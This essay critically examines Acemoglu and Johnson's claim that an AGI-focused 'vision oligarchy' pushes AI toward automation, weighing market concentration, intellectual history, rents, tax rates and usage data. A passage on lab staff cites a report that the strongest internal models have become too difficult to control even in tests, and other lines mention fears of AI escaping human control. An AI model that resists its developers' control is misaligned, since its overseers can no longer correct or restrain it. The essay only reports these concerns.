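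Bruno Caprettini, an economist at the University of St Gallen, likes the theory. But Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, objects that a theory about powerful people promoting their own ideas does little to explain why ideas that start at the margins often win. Saint-Simon's ideas in the canal story are an example. Few people paid attention to him while he was alive, but his followers later helped build France's railways and inspired Lesseps. Caprettini suggests that some visions may succeed partly because of their content. He also wanted more cases of technologies that societies debated and rejected.

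This reasoning also risks being circular. If the only evidence that someone had the power to persuade is that people followed them, every success confirms the theory and nothing could count against it. The British investors are a useful example because they heard Lesseps make the same case and did not invest. He had not yet succeeded at Suez, which fits the theory, but their government also opposed the canal, and that alone might explain their refusal.

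### Who builds the leading AI systems

Acemoglu and Johnson think AI now has a "vision oligarchy", a group of technology leaders with similar backgrounds, worldviews, passions and blind spots. They write that this group has influence because its members are commercially successful, have a compelling story and impress the journalists, politicians and academics who shape public opinion. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a hostile review in a libertarian magazine, criticizes them for making the group sound "hegemonic and monolithic". Johnson was more careful when he spoke to Edwards, saying that the argument wasn't personal, since everyone has their own perspective, and asking whether people want "1 or 2 or 10 people to drive the discussion".

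Companies build most of the leading systems. In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu uses 2023 data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. In these data, industry alone accounted for 57% of AI research, universities alone for 12%, and collaborations between the two for 26%, so companies were involved in 83%. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked.

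Universities cannot match the companies' computing power. In 2021 industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, a rough guide to how much computing each side could afford. That year the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Industry's money has also drawn researchers away from universities. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Leading models have since become far more expensive to train, so universities have probably fallen further behind.

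Capital is concentrated too, though the available figures are only indirect evidence about AI. According to Acemoglu's slides, seven companies make up 60% of the NASDAQ, the American stock exchange where many technology companies are listed. But a company's market value reflects everything it does, and AI may be a small part of that. Johnson told Edwards that about 95% of the world's spending on AI development outside China seems to take place in the United States; he did not know how much China spends. That figure is little evidence of how many people decide how the money is spent.

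All of this supports the claim that few companies can build the most capable systems. It is weaker support for Acemoglu's "handful of people", because a company's investors, managers, researchers and customers may want different things.

### What AI's leaders have in common

The people who run AI companies could be alike in their backgrounds, their beliefs or what they stand to gain. Showing that they are alike in one way doesn't show that they are alike in the others. A company could hire people from many more backgrounds and still pursue the same goal, and two executives with the same goal could be rivals.

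Johnson described the bosses of big technology companies to Edwards as highly educated, "mostly white, and mostly men", and said they naturally invent things for people like themselves. He gave no figures for them or for the wider AI workforce. The leaders whom the book quotes as believers in AI are more varied. They include Google's Sundar Pichai, who grew up in India, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who is British, and Robin Li, who co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu. They are all powerful men with a technical education, but if they share a vision, nationality and ethnicity do not explain it.

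The book offers better evidence of shared beliefs. Hassabis and Li both expect AI to improve life enormously. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, accepts that progress may hurt for a long time. "Could we have a bad twenty years? Absolutely," he says, but he still expects the future to be better than the present. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk fear AI that escapes human control, but argue that even they believe technology is mostly good and that society must rely on it to solve its problems. That belief is very broad, though. Many people outside the industry hold it, and someone could share it fully and still prefer to build tools for nurses and electricians. To explain why AI is heading towards automation, Acemoglu needs the leaders to share something more specific, such as the ideal of machines that surpass people.

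AI companies' interests overlap only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compete for the same customers and researchers. But all AI companies gain when businesses buy more AI and when governments don't restrict its sale, so they could push in the same direction without sharing any ideology.

### Disagreement among researchers and staff

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers, and most of those who replied put building systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson that a vision with AGI as its highest goal dominates the whole AI community. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a small group's vision can steer the technology, because most of the researchers who answered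 don't decide what the biggest companies train.

Some staff at those companies have doubts too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a dispute inside both companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have become so difficult to control, even in tests. Others think the problem can be fixed. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models altogether.

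People inside the AI laboratories do disagree, but the argument Mills describes is mostly about safety. Someone can think a model is too dangerous to release and still believe that people should eventually build machines more capable than themselves. Only the employees who want to stop training clearly reject the present course, and even they may want a pause instead of a different goal. Anthropic and OpenAI can also overrule their staff, and Acemoglu and Johnson's theory is about whose view wins.

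Keeping the best models internal, which some employees favour as a safety measure, would make the concentration of power worse. Fewer people could use the most capable systems, and outsiders would find it harder to know what those systems can do.

### Do open-weight models spread the power?

In a July 2026 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen called the AI market "extraordinarily competitive" and asked Acemoglu why anyone should worry about AI centralising power. He pointed to models that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Many large American companies already use such models, often Chinese ones, and Cowen said some people put them only nine months behind the best proprietary systems.

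Acemoglu replied that he goes "back and forth" on this. He gave roughly a 30% chance, a number he admitted making up, that the companies that train the large general models will not end up with most of the power. Competitors can increasingly copy such models by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. The profits might then go to companies that build applications, or to chipmakers such as Nvidia. Cowen asked why the chance wasn't 95%. Acemoglu pointed to the rivalry between America and China and to the enormous sums that investors are putting into OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks those investments make sense only if a few companies will take most of the market.

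Investors may be wrong about that, as Lesseps's were. But Acemoglu's 30% also covers two very different outcomes. Power over AI will be much more widely spread if thousands of companies building applications take the profits, but it will just move to another very large company if Nvidia takes them.

More fundamentally, Cowen argued that centralised knowledge need not mean centralised power. Most of the gains from electricity and antibiotics went to the people who used them, and he expects the same of AI. He is probably right that open weights give users real choices. Without asking anyone in Silicon Valley, a hospital can adapt a published model to help its nurses, and a company can adapt one to replace its call centre. This is a good reason to doubt that a handful of people decide what AI is used for.

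The companies that train leading models have more say over what AI is able to do. A hospital, for example, could never afford to train such a model, so it has to start with abilities that another organisation chose to develop. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to copy a stronger one, does not change this much because the developer also copies many of the choices behind the stronger model. A dozen companies can therefore compete fiercely on price while all following the same developer's choices.

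Acemoglu told Cowen that "true decentralization" would come more from models built for particular fields with high-quality data than from copies of one model meant to do everything. He also said that China has more of these specialised models than the United States. If so, AI leaders in the two countries are already making somewhat different choices, even though the book includes Baidu's co-founder among the believers.

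## The ideal of machines that surpass people, and its rival

Competing companies could still build the same kind of AI if their leaders agree on what AI is for. Acemoglu thinks they do agree, though his name for the shared idea has changed. In *Power and Progress*, he and Johnson called it the "AI illusion", meaning a rush to automate work and monitor people (passage reprinted in Mind Matters, 2023). In the February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues instead describe an ideological vision with AGI as its highest goal. At the paper's launch, Acemoglu connected the two ideas by calling AGI the "apogee" of AI as an automation technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper*.

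People can hold one of these ideas without the other. An insurance executive can automate a claims department without caring whether machines surpass people, and a physicist can want a machine that does physics better than any person without wanting anyone to lose a job. The charge of ideology is mainly about the ideal of AGI, which itself contains several separate claims.

### A forecast, a value and a method

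"Machines will surpass people" is a forecast, which can be tested once someone specifies the tasks and the date. "Building such machines is the highest aim" is a value. People can reject it, but no experiment can prove it false. The reasons for holding it may still be factual, so someone who wants AGI because they expect it to cure cancer would have reason to reconsider if it can't. "Measure progress by comparing machines with people" is a method that works well for some purposes and badly for others. Researchers can use it to test whether a program reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, but not whether the program would make the radiologist more accurate.

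Acemoglu attacks all three, usually in different places. He attacked the forecast in his 2023 Senate testimony, and in a February 2026 paper he and his co-authors were still "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". The passage on ideology in the same paper is about the value, as is a World Bank slide in which Acemoglu argues that the prevailing vision often leads people to undervalue humans. He attacks the method most directly in *Reframing AI* (2023), an essay for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research institute, where he proposes focusing on machines' usefulness instead of their intelligence.

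The distinction matters because he has changed his mind mostly about the forecast. Even if AGI arrived next year, he could still deny that it was the best thing to build. The forecast can also influence investment by itself, even when the managers who believe it dread the result. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an organisation expecting AGI within a few years may see little point in tools for workers, because AGI would soon overtake them.

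In the World Bank slides, Acemoglu also argues that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence. If the two were alike, he says, AGI and automation would be the natural path. People learn from a few examples and from each other, and they test hypotheses by imagining what might happen, while machines find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He concludes that the two are more likely to be complements than substitutes.

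That conclusion doesn't follow from the difference alone. A power loom works nothing like a weaver's arms, but it replaced the weavers. Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on the quality and price of its output, not on how it produces that output.

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

Acemoglu traces the ideal to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The game judges the machine purely by comparing it with a person. Turing also contributed to the forecast, since he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field. But he offered his predictions as conjectures that might suggest useful research, and he did not claim that building such machines was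 the best thing a scientist could do.

Turing noticed that a computer would give itself away in his game by being too good at arithmetic, so it would have to make mistakes on purpose. That same skill is the main strength of the calculator, Acemoglu's example of a machine that isn't intelligent but is extremely useful, because it saves people time and lets them do more sophisticated work.

Acemoglu next turns to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans",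 and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

Having machines solve problems reserved for humans comes close to automation, and self-improvement could take a machine well past its makers. But McCarthy and colleagues did not propose to surpass people or rank their project above other kinds of science. Acemoglu can fairly trace the method and an early version of the forecast to Turing and Dartmouth, but neither source is good evidence for the value placed on surpassing people, which is the part he calls ideological.

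He also thinks science fiction has helped the ideal, because robots that complement people don't make such good stories. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that science fiction influenced researchers, and the stories could have turned them against the ideal. In *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", the machines wipe out nearly all of humanity.

### Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart

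Acemoglu told Axios that researchers modelled AI on the human brain from the beginning. Others had proposed AI that complements people, he said, but "the AI community never got on board with them". He has in mind the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart.

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", as quoted by Vice. But he did not doubt what machines could do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described a program that could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He thought the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, but that this level might keep rising.

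Wiener objected that a capable machine may be hard to control. He wrote that a slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but can't fully have both. He also imagined a bottle factory run by a program to maximise production. The program might bankrupt the factory's owner by filling the warehouse before anyone realised that the machines should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's later book *God & Golem, Inc.* comes closer to Acemoglu's charge of ideology. In it he describes "gadget worshipers", who are impatient with human limitations and admire machines for being free of them. They also like having someone or something else to blame for a dangerous decision. When such a man learns that a machine can do some of his subordinates' work, he is delighted, because it will obey him and never talk back. Wiener offered no data on how common these people were, and he admitted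 that the wish to escape responsibility was hard to establish in any particular case.

Acemoglu's favourite text in this tradition is Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In both the slides and the February paper, he quotes Licklider's hope that brains and computers would work in close partnership. Licklider began by tracking his own working hours in 1957, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours making six sets of experimental results comparable, then needed a few seconds to see what they showed. He wanted computers to do the preparation while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

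In Acemoglu's task model, much of this is automation. Licklider had spent some of his hours teaching an assistant to plot graphs. A computer that plotted them would have been a partner to Licklider but a replacement for the assistant. This doesn't make it a bad idea, but whether a machine complements or replaces people can depend on which worker is considered.

Licklider also conceded, in a passage Acemoglu does not quote, that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered uniquely human. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he granted that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He was arguing for symbiosis in the period before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little important military thinking on their own before 1980. That left five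 years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

Two of Acemoglu's three forerunners took the forecast seriously. They disagreed with AI's enthusiasts mainly about what to build in the meantime and what could go wrong. This helps Acemoglu by showing that someone can expect very capable machines and still want to build tools for people. But it also means he can't rely on Licklider to show that partnership is the permanent goal.

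Engelbart proposed the fullest alternative to Turing's method. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) treats a person, the person's tools, language and working methods, and the training to use them as one system. He argued that engineers should try to improve the whole system's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He imagined a writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts, much as a word processor does now. He thought that writers who could reorganise a draft easily would follow more complicated trains of thought, and then invent ways of working that had been impractical before. He expected this to be a larger gain than faster typing.

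On this approach, a researcher compares a person who has the tool with a person who doesn't, instead of comparing the tool with the person. Some researchers already study current AI this way. In one experiment cited in Acemoglu's slides, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, could work up to 56% faster.

Acemoglu and Johnson call this aim "machine usefulness". They think machines should be judged by how much they help people, not by how closely they match them. In a lecture reported in MIT's *Who will benefit from AI?* (2023), Acemoglu said, "The objective is not to make machines intelligent in and of themselves". He and Johnson also give a political reason in a New York Times essay quoted in MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?*, arguing that giving workers more say and better tools would strengthen the groups that can stand up to large technology companies.

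Machine usefulness, like the ideal of AGI, is partly a value, so nobody can prove it true or false. It also leaves open whom the machine should be useful to. A tool that lets a programmer work 56% faster is useful to that programmer, but the employer may respond by hiring fewer programmers. The tool would pass Engelbart's test, but Acemoglu would also want to know what happened to the other programmers.

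### How well the history holds up

Acemoglu and colleagues write that AI has focused on machines that can outthink people at all cognitive tasks "since its inception". That does not fit well with what most AI researchers did for several decades. In the 1980s, many of them built expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as diagnosing infections or configuring computer orders. Later, researchers worked on recognising speech, filtering spam and recommending products. The term AGI caught on only in the 2000s, largely among people who thought the field had given up on its original ambition.

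One of them was the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who in his 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* urged researchers to build general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special program for each task. He had to argue for this because not everyone was already doing it. But the essay also contains good evidence for Acemoglu's view. Nilsson proposed testing machines by whether they could do the jobs that people do for pay, which is very close to OpenAI's later definition of AGI. The essay therefore combines the forecast, the method and the automation of work, nearly twenty years before ChatGPT.

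The rival tradition also had successes. Licklider had imagined "thinking centers" that combined a library with powerful computers, and a network to connect them. In 1962 he joined ARPA, the US defence research agency, where he funded interactive computing, including Engelbart's work. The agency later built the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, Engelbart invented the computer mouse and demonstrated it in 1968 in what admirers call the "Mother of All Demos". Hundreds of millions of people use technologies descended from these inventions at work every day.

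The two camps were also less separate than Acemoglu suggests. Licklider's office at ARPA paid for AI research as well. John McCarthy, who named the field, was an early advocate of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Licklider considered time-sharing essential to symbiosis. There was some friction between McCarthy and Wiener, whom McCarthy did not want to accept "as guru" or have to argue with, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. But that sounds more like a clash of personalities than a dispute about whether machines should replace people.

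The success of personal computing poses a deeper problem for Acemoglu. Personal computers came from the tradition he prefers, yet he counts office software among the causes of rising wage inequality. If he is right about that, a better vision among inventors is not enough. He could answer that employers bought the computers to cut clerical costs, whatever Engelbart had intended. That is probably right, but it blames employers more and the ideals of computer scientists less.

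A narrower claim about more recent history survives. A minority kept the goal of general intelligence alive, and some of its members founded or joined companies that became very rich. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both set out to build general systems. This version fits Acemoglu and Johnson's theory of persuasion better than the claim that everyone in the field always had the same goal. It also fits the 2025 survey in which most AI researchers who replied did not put AGI first. But it makes Turing and Dartmouth much less important to the explanation, which then rests mostly on events of the last fifteen years or so.

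### Other accounts of the ideal

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has a similar worry but puts less emphasis on ideology. Brynjolfsson (2022) thinks human-like AI could bring enormous wealth, more leisure and even a better understanding of ourselves. But if it automates people's work instead of augmenting it, wealth and power may become concentrated, and workers whose labour is no longer needed may have no bargaining power with which to improve their position. He calls this the Turing Trap. He argues that different groups find the trap tempting in large part because of incentives that favour automation, so his argument would hold even if no one involved considered AGI a noble goal.

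The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put far more weight on belief. In a 2024 article they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. They connect these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Their account offers a reason, missing from the Dartmouth proposal, why someone might think it was a duty to build superior minds. But the movements disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI soon, and the history of an idea can't show why a company trains a particular model.

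A 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, is closer to a critique of the method. They argue that researchers don't agree on what AGI means, so the goal creates a false appearance of consensus and hides choices about whom AI should benefit. They want researchers to name several goals, each more specific than AGI. This criticism is useful to Acemoglu because it doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or far away.

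Accelerationism is more about the speed of technology than its direction. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that it is now influencing AI development. They describe its Silicon Valley form, "effective accelerationism", as a belief in fast, unconstrained technological progress under free markets, with intelligence and energy use each increasing the other without limit. They don't trace its influence on any particular company's decisions.

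Like Acemoglu, O'Neill and colleagues want tools that increase people's autonomy, but they blame the pursuit of economic growth itself and reject much of his economics. Acemoglu wants AI to raise productivity and thinks that useful machines would raise it more. He could therefore agree with an accelerationist that growth is good while disagreeing about AI.

### Why the laboratories want AGI

The people building AGI give reasons that are easy to understand. OpenAI's charter commits the company to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He hoped this would prevent or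 cure almost all infectious diseases and eliminate most cancer.

OpenAI wants to automate research. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both milestones are named after jobs that its own employees do, so the company is still comparing machines with people. The reasoning is that if scientific discovery improves people's lives and researchers are scarce, a machine that can do research would be worth more than almost any other tool.

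In all these documents AGI is a means to something else, so the value placed on it is more open to evidence than Acemoglu's phrase "highest possible pursuit" suggests. If the purpose is to cure diseases, people can ask whether general systems are the fastest way to do so, and whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere. To show that the laboratories hold an ideology and not just a hopeful opinion, Acemoglu would need cases in which they pursued AGI even though the evidence favoured another route.

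In his slides, Acemoglu gives an example of another route, AI that complements human creativity. He cites the work of Demis Hassabis, John Jumper and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis and Jumper's system, AlphaFold, predicted the structures of almost all known proteins but could do little else. A believer in AGI can reply that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and that few diseases have such good data. A general system might be able to choose the experiments and collect the data too. Hassabis evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches, since the company he runs built AlphaFold while it was trying to build AGI.

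## Ideology or incentives?

If laboratories want AGI mostly for what it could do, their leaders might build something else if they expected less of it. Acemoglu's third premise implies that they would. But he also gives several other reasons why AI leans towards automation, and most of them don't depend on what leaders believe about AGI.

In their February 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much current work on AI aims at automation, and that they rely on "anecdotal evidence". They state as fact that the field holds a vision focused on AGI, but write "we suspect" when they claim that this vision shapes how the technology develops. Premise three depends on the vision having that effect.

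They also consider the possibility that nothing has gone wrong. Tools for workers may be hard to build or less profitable than the alternatives. They doubt that this is the full explanation, and look for reasons why firms might neglect such tools even when the tools would be profitable.

### Why employers automate

The simplest reason is that customers want to save money. A company can estimate fairly easily what it would save by cutting ten jobs, but it is harder to predict what those ten people might achieve with better tools. If developers believe their customers care mainly about costs, they will build automation first. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct this eventually, because anyone with a more profitable tool should find buyers, so they need other reasons why it might not.

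One is that managers may not want the most productive tool. Managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members, or even to get rid of the union. Other managers may want a larger share of the profits. Suppose a company has a hit product that only its own staff know how to make. The staff can bargain for more than they would earn elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. The managers can take back some of that money by making the staff easier to replace.

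This can make the economy poorer. Say a worker earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, where the work would be worth $20. A machine can do the first job for $25 an hour, so the firm buys it and saves $2 an hour. The economy gains $20 of work from the worker's new job but uses $25 of machinery to do the old one, so it loses $5 an hour. If the first job had paid $20, the firm would not have automated it.

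In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) tried to measure this effect in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They used data on robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery in 49 industries to estimate what share of each group's tasks firms had automated. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

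Rents are hard to observe directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage losses within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earn no rents, so their wages should fall only because firms need fewer people like them. Members with better jobs should also lose their rents, so their wages should fall further. The data fit this pattern. For every ten percentage points of tasks that a group lost, wages fell by about 16% among its lower-paid members and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Wages at the very top fell about as much as those at the bottom, perhaps because firms could not automate some of the best jobs.

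They estimate that the jobs firms automated had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. In their model, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and the loss of that extra pay accounts for ten of those percentage points. Over the 36-year period, automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and machinery used) by 3%, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net gain of at most 1.3%.

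These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that firms automated only routine tasks, and the data end well before ChatGPT's release. The 35% estimate is also uncertain. It dropped to 20% when Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same workers' pay before and after they lost a job. Smaller rents would mean that more of the productivity gain survived.

The model's most important feature for premise three is that it produces too much automation just by having firms choose whichever method is cheaper. Managers don't have to dislike workers, let alone believe in superhuman machines. The same is true of Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation*, where automation is excessive because firms ignore the pay that displaced workers lose.

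### Software companies and the start-ups they buy

Developers have incentives of their own. In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu points out that large technology companies make much of their money by selling software to other large companies, a business that suits automation. To build a good assistant for electricians, a developer would need to know a lot about electrical work and have records of many difficult repairs. Technology companies usually lack this expertise, and there is no good market for the data.

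He also blames advertising, which rewards companies for collecting data and holding people's attention. This incentive may explain misleading content and some kinds of surveillance, but it does little to explain why anyone would build a program to do an accountant's job.

Past success in selling automation can lead a company to keep selling it, because the company already has the engineers, sales staff and customers for it. It may also see tools for workers as a threat to its existing products. Such tools can take years to develop, and workers sometimes resist them because they have to learn new skills.

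Many start-ups plan to sell their technology to one of the large companies or build their products on its platform, so they have good reason to make what that company wants rather than try something different. Market concentration can therefore influence developers outside the dominant firms.

Acemoglu's July 2026 essay, which 虎嗅网 translated, contains a good example, although he uses it to make a point about slow adoption. In 1997 Dragon Systems released the first program that could transcribe natural, continuous speech. Acemoglu, who had developed repetitive strain injury in both arms that year, found it almost 95% accurate. A Belgian company bought Dragon in 2000 and went bankrupt within months. The next owner gradually turned from consumers to hospitals and businesses, and so did Microsoft after it took over in 2022. Acemoglu thinks dictation software for personal computers is only slightly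 better now than it was in 2000.

That is one user's harsh verdict. But if he is even partly right, a series of owners held back a tool that helped people work, and they did it for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Taxes on workers and on software

Acemoglu has clearer numbers for taxes than for any other cause. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) combines American taxes into effective rates on labour and on different kinds of capital. It puts the rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose when they find work. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a purchase sooner.

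The 2017 reform let firms deduct the full price of equipment immediately, but only for five years. By 2025 they could deduct only 40% immediately. Congress then permanently restored the full deduction in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), this cut the effective tax rate for corporations from 10.8% to 3.3% on equipment, and from 20.2% to 1.8% on ready-made software. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series because the service uses a different method, but they show that the law now favours software even more.

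This can affect whether a firm hires a worker or buys a program that does the same job. In an invented example, the worker wants $44,700 a year after tax. At a tax rate of 25.5%, the firm has to spend $60,000 on pay and benefits to provide that.

The program costs $200,000 and loses $50,000 in value each year. The firm's investors also want a 4% return after tax, which is $8,000. The tax on capital applies to this return, not the purchase price. At a rate of 10%, the firm has to earn $8,889 to leave the investors with $8,000, so the program costs it $58,889 a year. That is $1,111 less than the worker costs, so the firm buys the program. Without any taxes, the worker would have cost $44,700 and the program $58,000.

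Nearly all the distortion in this example comes from the tax on the worker. Cutting the program's tax rate from 20.2% to 1.8%, as the 2025 law did for ready-made software, reduces its annual cost by only about $1,900. That would change the decision only if the two options were already close in cost. The Congressional Research Service also expects a modest effect. It calculates that the law's deduction rules made capital 2.3% cheaper for businesses to use, which would raise investment by about 1.4%.

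The example also assumes that the worker insists on the same take-home pay whatever the tax rate. If workers accept lower pay when taxes rise, they bear part of the tax, and the firm has less reason to replace them.

Critics dispute the comparison between the two rates. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* points out that firms can already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. But the deduction only removes the firm's income tax on that money. The worker still owes income and payroll taxes, which make up most of the 25.5%. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%, and that the apparent gap is mostly a matter of timing. But few of the workers whose jobs firms are likely to automate pay the top rate, and much of the country's corporate stock is in funds and accounts that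 owe no further tax on its returns.

The critics' argument about timing is stronger. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on the 2020 paper, notes that immediate deduction only brings forward deductions that the firm would have received anyway. Getting them earlier isn't worth much when interest rates are low. Zwick also cites studies in which firms or areas that benefited most from the tax break bought more equipment without reducing total employment, although one found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

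At the same event, the economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that Acemoglu and colleagues had so little direct evidence that relative taxes affect automation. He had expected them to compare countries or industries with different rates. American law clearly taxes work more heavily than software, but it is still uncertain how much this has changed the direction of technology. The law also treats some spending on workers generously. The Congressional Research Service puts the corporate tax rate on training that is useful only to one firm at 1.8%, the same as for software.

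### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose, in another invented case, that a tool which helps workers would return 10 to a company and a tool which replaces them would return 9, yet the company builds the second. Perhaps its chief executive thinks machines that surpass people are worth building for their own sake and values that at 2, which makes the second tool worth 11. A tax advantage worth 2 would have the same effect, as would taking 2 from the workers' rents, or a mix of all three. An outsider who sees only the decision can conclude that something other than the ordinary return was worth more than 1, but can't tell what it was.

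In practice, outsiders don't know the 10 or the 9 either. If the replacement tool would have returned 11 from the start, the company made the more profitable choice.

Asking the chief executive might not reveal whether ideology influenced the decision. An executive who expects AGI to make the tool for workers obsolete in three years may estimate its return at 7 instead of 10. They would sincerely say that they were maximising profit, even though a different belief would have led them to a different decision.

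Economists usually deal with this kind of problem by finding cases in which only one cause changes. Acemoglu has not done this for ideology. In the 2020 tax paper, he and his co-authors suggest that automation may be excessive partly because it attracts "the best minds in many fields" and the most influential companies favour it, but they leave the size of this effect to future research. In *Distorted Innovation*, three years later, he did the same with researchers' beliefs. By February 2026 he and his colleagues were more confident about ideology, but they still had not measured its effect.

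### AGI before there were customers

OpenAI's early history provides some of the missing evidence. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and did not sell access to a model until 2020. In its first years it had no customers who wanted to cut their wage bills, no software business to protect and no shareholders waiting for a profit. The incentives Acemoglu lists can't explain why its donors and researchers chose to pursue AGI.

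This is good evidence that beliefs affect what people try to build, but weaker evidence for the particular belief Acemoglu has in mind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email became public through Musk's lawsuit.) A person could agree with both claims and still wish that nobody would build AGI.

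We also can't infer from OpenAI's founding why the company continues. It now has investors, paying customers and thousands of employees skilled in training large general models. If its board replaced Altman with someone who had no interest in machines that surpass people, the new chief executive would still have strong commercial reasons to train the next model. So ideology may have influenced the direction of AI much more in 2015 than it does today. If path dependence is as strong as Acemoglu thinks, the effects of that early influence could last long after everyone has stopped believing in the original goal.

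### Who uses AI to replace people, and who uses it to help them

AI's customers have much less reason than its developers to care about AGI, so it helps to look at how they use the models. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, published figures on this in September 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use involved handing a task over to the model, compared with about half among people using the ordinary Claude app. Anthropic trained the models for both groups, so its ideology can't easily explain the difference.

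These figures cover tasks, not jobs, and a worker who hands over one tedious task may end up with a better job. Businesses also connect a model to their software precisely when they want it to work without much supervision, so the comparison exaggerates how far their aims differ from other people's. Still, the comparison suggests that customers strongly influence whether AI automates work or assists workers.

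There is no comparable count of products, and plenty of companies sell tools that help workers. GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant, was one of the first commercial successes of generative AI. To show that ideology holds such tools back, Acemoglu would need examples of companies that turned them down despite expecting them to be more profitable. He and his co-authors offer only an "informal assessment" that firms aren't adopting enough of these tools.

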